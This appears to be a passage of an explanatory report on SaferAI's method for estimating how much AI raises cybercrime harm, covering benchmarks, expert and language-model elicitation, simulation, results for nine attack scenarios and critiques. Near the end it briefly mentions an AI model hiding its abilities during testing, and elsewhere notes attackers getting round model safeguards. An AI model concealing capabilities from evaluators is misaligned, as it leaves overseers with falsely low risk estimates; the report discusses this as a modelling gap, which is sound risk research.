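Next, the team needs a measure of how much an AI could help. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI would be more informative than a benchmark, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested, whereas a benchmark can be run cheaply on every new model. The team looked through 24 cybersecurity benchmarks for one with realistic tasks, fixed scoring, a clear order of difficulty and room for models to improve.

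The team kept two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The team ranks them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no dependable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranks the tasks in several ways, a voting rule merges the rankings, and an expert checks part of the result.

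The team matches each factor to whichever benchmark seems more relevant, but some of the matches are poor. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the team uses Cybench for the extortion stage, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give at least some indication of how well the attackers can lock files.

The team then picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asks experts what value the factor would take if the attackers had full access to an AI and this was the hardest task that AI could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts are supposed to consider what else such an AI could probably do, since a criminal would rarely need to solve that exact task.

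The five answers give the team five points on a graph relating AI ability to, say, the chance of initial access, and the team can draw a line through them. To place a real model on the graph, the team uses its benchmark score to estimate the hardest task it can solve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, so the team matched it to a task at the corresponding level of difficulty. This assumes that a model that can solve one task can also solve every easier one. The uplift is the difference between the value at the model's point on the line and the baseline.

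The experts answer by the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the model alone and gives a first estimate with written reasons.
2. The group discusses the answers, especially where they differ most, while superforecasters question the reasoning.
3. Each expert gives a second estimate alone. Nobody has to agree with the group or change an answer.
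4. The team combines the second estimates.

For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally a confidence rating, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two bounds. The protocol's designers found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own range and then rate it. The rating also matters for the calculation, because if two experts both answer "40% to 70%" but one is 60% sure and the other 95%, the model should treat the first expert's estimate as much more uncertain.

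Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part, and they worked only on the ransomware scenario. To reduce their workload, the team didn't ask about probabilities that were already at least 85% in the baseline, since AI could hardly raise those. Each expert still had to estimate ten factors at five levels of ability, or 50 estimates per round.

### Why the last step needs a simulation

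The $102 million above comes from multiplying the most likely values, and Murray and colleagues say this is only a simple multiplication. The result isn't the mean, because a factor's average can differ from its most likely value. The number of gangs is most likely 10, but it could be 40 and can't fall below zero, so its average is higher than 10. Some of the probabilities are skewed the other way, with averages below their most likely values. Multiplying the ends of the ranges gives about $29,000 a year at the low end and $16 billion at the high end, but all the factors would almost never be that low or that high at once.

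The team therefore turns each answer into a curve showing how plausible the expert finds each value. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, a family of curves that can lean left or right but always stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as dollars or gangs it uses the PERT distribution, a beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with its peak at the most likely value *m*. Its mean is:

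mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A computer finds the minimum *a* and maximum *b* that best fit the expert's range and confidence, so they differ from the 5th and 95th percentiles in the table. If the fit for the number of gangs gave a minimum of 0.5 and a maximum of 67.5, the mean would be (0.5 + 40 + 67.5) / 6 = 18, and that change alone would raise the $102 million to about $184 million.

The curves go into a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box holds the possible values of one factor, and an arrow from one box to another means the second depends on the first. The benchmark scores are at the top. When an analyst sets a score, the boxes below it switch to the curves the experts gave for that level of ability.

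The team then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 100,000 runs, the computer draws one value for every factor from its curve, with more likely values drawn more often, and calculates the total annual harm. From these totals, the team can read off the mean, the median or the share above a given amount. An analyst could then say, for instance, that if a model passes a certain score, there is a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare that with a risk tolerance. The spread of totals reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages, but not how harm varies by chance from year to year.

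On each run, the computer picks one expert at random and takes all the values from that expert's curves, because an expert who expects AI to help criminals a lot will probably give high answers throughout. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 5% success rate and another expects 40 gangs with 20%. If every gang makes one attempt, the first expects 0.5 successful attacks and the second expects 8, for an average of 4.25. Mixing their answers would add two combinations that neither expert believes in, each with 2 successful attacks, and the average would fall to about 3.1. Extreme outcomes would also look rarer than the experts think they are.

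### Language models in place of experts

Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, and this cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. Nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, and few people know both AI and cybercrime well enough to make them. The team therefore also tried LLM estimators, which are language models prompted to answer as experts would.

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona has a career history, a way of reasoning and a declared bias. The defender, for example, makes conservative estimates of what attackers can do. The personas are meant to provide some of the variety of a real panel, although all five run on the same model and presumably share its blind spots.

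The prompts lead the model through two stages. It first analyses the benchmark task and works out what else an AI that could solve it could do. Then it sets a plausible range for the factor, criticises its own reasoning and settles on a figure. The instructions also say that it has been overconfident in the past. The team tried adding a second round of estimates, but saw no significant improvement and returned to a single round. A human expert checked all the uplift values for implausible results.

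In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used much the same personas to imitate a human panel more closely. Another language model, acting as mediator, summarises the first-round arguments without attributing them, and each persona then revises its answer. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber report, so the two projects are not entirely separate.

### Other ways to estimate the risk

Several AI companies have begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and divides it into smaller claims, whereas a risk model describes an attack from beginning to end. Murray and colleagues consider the two complementary, since a risk estimate can be evidence in a safety case. A safety case is hard to quantify directly because the uncertainty in its claims accumulates.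 If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only about 60% certain. Murray and colleagues admit that their own method partly shares this problem.

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) estimate an attack's cost to the attacker. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez's team drew on more than 12,000 real cases involving AI, looked for stages that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI lowers the cost of those stages. Cost is probably the more natural measure for a criminal business, and Murray's team concedes that it may give a simpler notion of uplift. They chose probability because it means the same thing in every field, while cost has to combine time, money and knowledge in one unit.

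Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) ask for less precision, placing likelihood and severity in broad bands that each span orders of magnitude and reading the risk off a ten-level matrix. Their formula for likelihood has three terms: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Because the ransomware inputs are so rough, bands may be a more honest way to report the total. But a safeguard that halved the risk could leave it in the same band, hiding a change that a company would want to know about when deciding whether to pay for the safeguard.

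The simplest alternative is to ask experts for the total risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Experts can allow for any route to disaster they think of, including ones that a model built from stages would miss. But the totals can't be used to tell whether the fivefold increase comes from more attempts or a higher success rate, which call for different safeguards.

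## What did the cyber risk studies find, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

SaferAI first tried to link benchmark scores to probabilities in a small pilot. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues reported the results in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* in March 2025, nine months before the study of nine scenarios. The pilot covered one step of one attack, in which a criminal gang has tricked its way into a large American company by email and now needs working malware. Forecasters had already put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The team showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI could solve.

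They thought the models of the time would raise the chance by 5 to 10 percentage points, to 30–35%, and that an AI that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

Very few people produced these figures. The team invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. Two of the seven had misunderstood the question, so the team dropped their answers, leaving five people for the harder tasks. These five were split between two discussion groups that disagreed. On the fourth task, the three in one group settled on 55% to 60%, and the two in the other on 33%. The first group reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill and would gain a lot from such an AI. The second thought that competition puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware development is messy and has many connected parts.

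A bigger panel would make the average more stable, but it wouldn't show how puzzle scores relate to crime. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't help and called for tests closer to real attacks. Their next study still relied on Cybench for many of its factors, because most alternatives were even less suitable.

### Nine scenarios

Murray is listed as first author on the December 2025 cyber report, although the companion methodology paper cites it as "Barrett et al.". In the report, Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI. The first represents the best AI of late 2025 and combines the results of two systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second is the saturated level, a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

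The nine human experts covered only ransomware against small firms, so LLM estimators supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios. The attacker levels in the table run from 1 for hobbyists to 5 for the most capable states.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud through phishing | 1 | Up, by more than in any other scenario |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Up, with more attacks but no better chance of success |
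| Stealing login details for resale | 2 | Up |
| Knocking services offline with floods of traffic | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against a small firm | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against a large firm | 3 | Down |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Up |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Up |
| Espionage | 5 | Down |

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still at the saturated level. Harm from amateur phishing rose most because the LLM estimators rated existing models as already able to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Apart from that case, attackers' skill had no clear relationship with how much AI helped them.

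To find out what drove the increase, the team divided it among the four factors. Expected harm is a product, so the logarithms of the changes add up, and each factor's share is:

**share = ln(value with AI ÷ baseline value) ÷ sum of the absolute logarithms for all four factors**

Suppose AI doubles the number of gangs, raises their success rate by half and changes nothing else. The harm triples. The extra gangs account for 63% of the increase and the higher success rate for 37%.

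No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and one that mattered greatly in one scenario could be negligible in another. If this is right, a safeguard aimed at one factor, such as making it harder for newcomers to start, would work well against some attacks and poorly against others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The LLM estimators' explanation was that attackers are more likely to be caught if they strike more often, and may lack the infrastructure to do so.

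In the small-firm ransomware model, the one with human estimates, AI also changes which steps of an attack are the biggest obstacles. Without AI, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines. With late-2025 AI, spreading is the bigger obstacle, because the experts expected AI to help much more with gaining administrator rights. A defender could use this to decide where to spend money, even if the model's dollar total were badly wrong.

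The team found no clear sign that AI lets ransomware criminals take on bigger victims. For infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large sites grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large sites grew less.

Murray and colleagues call all these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Why the risk seemed to fall

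The result that AI makes spies less dangerous is strange, since they could stop using it. It arises partly because the LLM-generated estimates assumed that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The estimates also allowed for the most skilled attackers being good enough to limit the problem.

The rest is a statistical side effect. The LLM estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, even though the prompt included the baseline's range. As an invented example, suppose the baseline for the number of gangs has a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 60. The PERT formula gives a mean of (0 + 40 + 60) / 6, or about 16.7. An LLM estimator that predicts AI will attract more gangs might give 6, 12 and 18, which has a mean of 12. Its most likely value is 20% higher than the baseline's, but its mean is 28% lower.

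In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell in this way. The same effects lowered some factors in the data theft, login theft and denial-of-service scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed them, so the overall rises in those three scenarios are probably too small. Any ranking of the nine scenarios therefore partly reflects how a language model writes its ranges. The finding that AI doesn't help ransomware gangs move up to larger firms is also doubtful, because the large-firm scenario is one of the two that fell.

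### People and language models on the same scenario

The nine experts and the LLM estimators both made estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms. The LLM probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, the LLM estimates were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies the estimates together. If an LLM estimator's figures for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage were each half the human figures, its total would be one-eighth of the human total. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the total uplift was in some cases more than ten times the LLM estimate. Murray and colleagues accept that the totals from LLM estimators may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of the nine scenarios.

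The human figure isn't a reliable standard either. Its mean lies above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values pulls it up. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability. Some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should, but others hardly did.

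The LLM estimators had different faults. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said it could also solve the easier ones. The human experts became much less certain as they moved from current AI to the saturated level, but the LLM estimators' uncertainty stayed roughly the same, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to forecast risk.

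In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report that their LLM estimator's uplift values differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when they described the same AI by its Cybench score and then by its BountyBench score. This shows that the estimator is consistent, but its values could still be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz argue that such estimators are practical because they are cheap enough to use widely and auditors can rerun them. Those are good reasons to keep testing them, but they don't help establish which of two totals that differ tenfold is closer to the truth.

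In one test, a reviewer caught all three falsified values among twelve probabilities, but he was checking baseline figures, which he could compare with his own knowledge of past attacks. There are no past attacks to compare with an uplift estimate for an AI that doesn't yet exist. One expert did look through all the LLM estimators' uplift values for implausible ones, but the team doesn't report planting errors among them, which would have been a more informative test.

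### What the models leave out

SaferAI has acknowledged that it hasn't validated the models against real incidents. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before a trial of attackers with and without AI, or comparing the models with data that security firms collect. One of their ransomware models predicts that each gang will launch many more double-extortion attacks, which both steal and lock data, once AI saturates the BountyBench benchmark. They expect the increase to be large enough for security analysts to notice. It would count heavily against the model if no such increase followed, but an increase would be harder to interpret, because AI and crime are both changing quickly and something else could have caused it.

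The models also assume that defences stay fixed. The team justifies this by saying that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but defenders can use the same abilities. *BountyBench* (2025) itself includes tasks in which an AI repairs a flaw as well as tasks in which it exploits one. When Anthropic found in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, it restricted access and gave priority to partners who would use the model to secure their systems.

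That decision also conflicts with the assumption that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for the chance of getting access, but they left it out because determined attackers could still get round the safeguards of the time. Without it, the models can't show how much a company reduces risk by restricting a model or improving its safeguards, which is one of the main things a company would want to know.

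Extreme losses are another gap. Suppose 999 attacks cost $0.8 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.8 million, and the single disaster accounts for more than half of it. An expert who pictures a typical attack will miss most of the harm. The team asked experts for a range around the average loss, which does little to make them think of such disasters. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

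The calculation also treats the factors as independent once the analyst has set the benchmark scores and chosen an expert, but a higher success rate would probably attract more gangs. The nine scenarios are too narrow to add up to the total cyber risk from a model, which is the figure a company would need to compare with its risk tolerance.

More estimates could fix most of these omissions. An AI model that hides its abilities during testing, or testers who fail to bring them out, would be a harder problem. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this would outweigh every other parameter if they included it, because test scores that are too low make the risk estimates too low in every scenario.

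### Cybench at 100%

The method requires benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Cybench met that condition in October 2025, when the team ran its simulations and the best score was 55%. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was given in each of ten trials. The company no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most capable models.

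Every factor linked to Cybench is therefore now at the far end of its graph. A stronger model can't score higher, so its estimated effect on those factors can't rise, even if it is much better at hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that scores on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which hid how much better the released version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

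Models may not yet score near the top of BountyBench, but nobody seems to have published scores on it for the leading models of 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists ten agents and has results for only 28% of the possible pairings of agent and task. The lack of BountyBench scores is a more serious problem than the limits of Cybench, because the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. An analyst who wanted to place a current model on SaferAI's graphs would have a Cybench score that no longer distinguishes between models and would have to run BountyBench.

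SaferAI plans to add other indicators, including cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI has to break into from start to finish. Cyber ranges are much closer to the scenarios. In outside tests that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems. This difference is directly relevant to comparing the ransomware and infrastructure scenarios, and it can't be inferred from a Cybench score of 100%. However, the ranges lacked many of the defences found in real networks.

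They may not last long as indicators either. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of the UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The human study of a single scenario took eight weeks, so SaferAI would need to repeat its surveys with harder tests almost continuously.

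### Should experts simply estimate the total?

In 2026, a critic and one of SaferAI's authors debated the approach online. The critic proposed showing experts a new model, describing everything it can do and asking them to estimate the total annual damage. He thought this would be more accurate than multiplying many small estimates, especially for a model such as Mythos Preview, whose likely effects are hard to predict from its benchmark scores.

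His main complaint was that the formula omits the considerations that could change the answer most. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, governments may intervene, and the easiest victims will already have been hit. An expert who estimates the total can allow for all of this. He added that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. SaferAI's formula combines them in only one way, so it would hide that disagreement.

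SaferAI's author replied that the experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. People who estimate a total may each be imagining a different attack, whereas people who answer a narrow question are more likely to be disagreeing about the same thing. Unlike a total, the breakdown also shows where the risk comes from. He cited older research that favours splitting questions up, but admitted that it might not apply to models of this kind. He also conceded that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions, and that SaferAI had not compared the two approaches because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

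The critic has the better argument about total damage, because the responses he lists are large and fixed factors can't represent them, but SaferAI's argument about choosing safeguards is stronger, as the shift in the ransomware bottleneck shows. SaferAI could make a first comparison of the two kinds of estimate with little extra work by asking its next panel for the total damage before showing them the factors. It says it wants to use both kinds in future and correct the detailed model against the direct estimate.

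### Biological risk and loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They think all of these involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They make no such claim for bias or unemployment.

SaferAI has said it is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Biological attacks are so rare that there are few cases to build a baseline from, although their absence in recent years limits how high the estimate can be. People who know both biology and AI may also be harder to find than people who know both hacking and AI. Others have started similar work. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti (2025) asked how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science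 undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. This links a possible experimental result directly to a harm, without using a puzzle score as an intermediate step.

Loss of control fits the method least well. The methodology paper says this risk has no baseline in the usual sense, because it doesn't exist without AI. In the online debate, SaferAI's author said the group was pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach to it. The paper's claim about loss of control is therefore still a hope, and the group isn't acting on it for now.

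SaferAI has released the code for its LLM estimators and promised to publish all nine cyber models in full. It also says it has begun working with government AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations build their own risk models.
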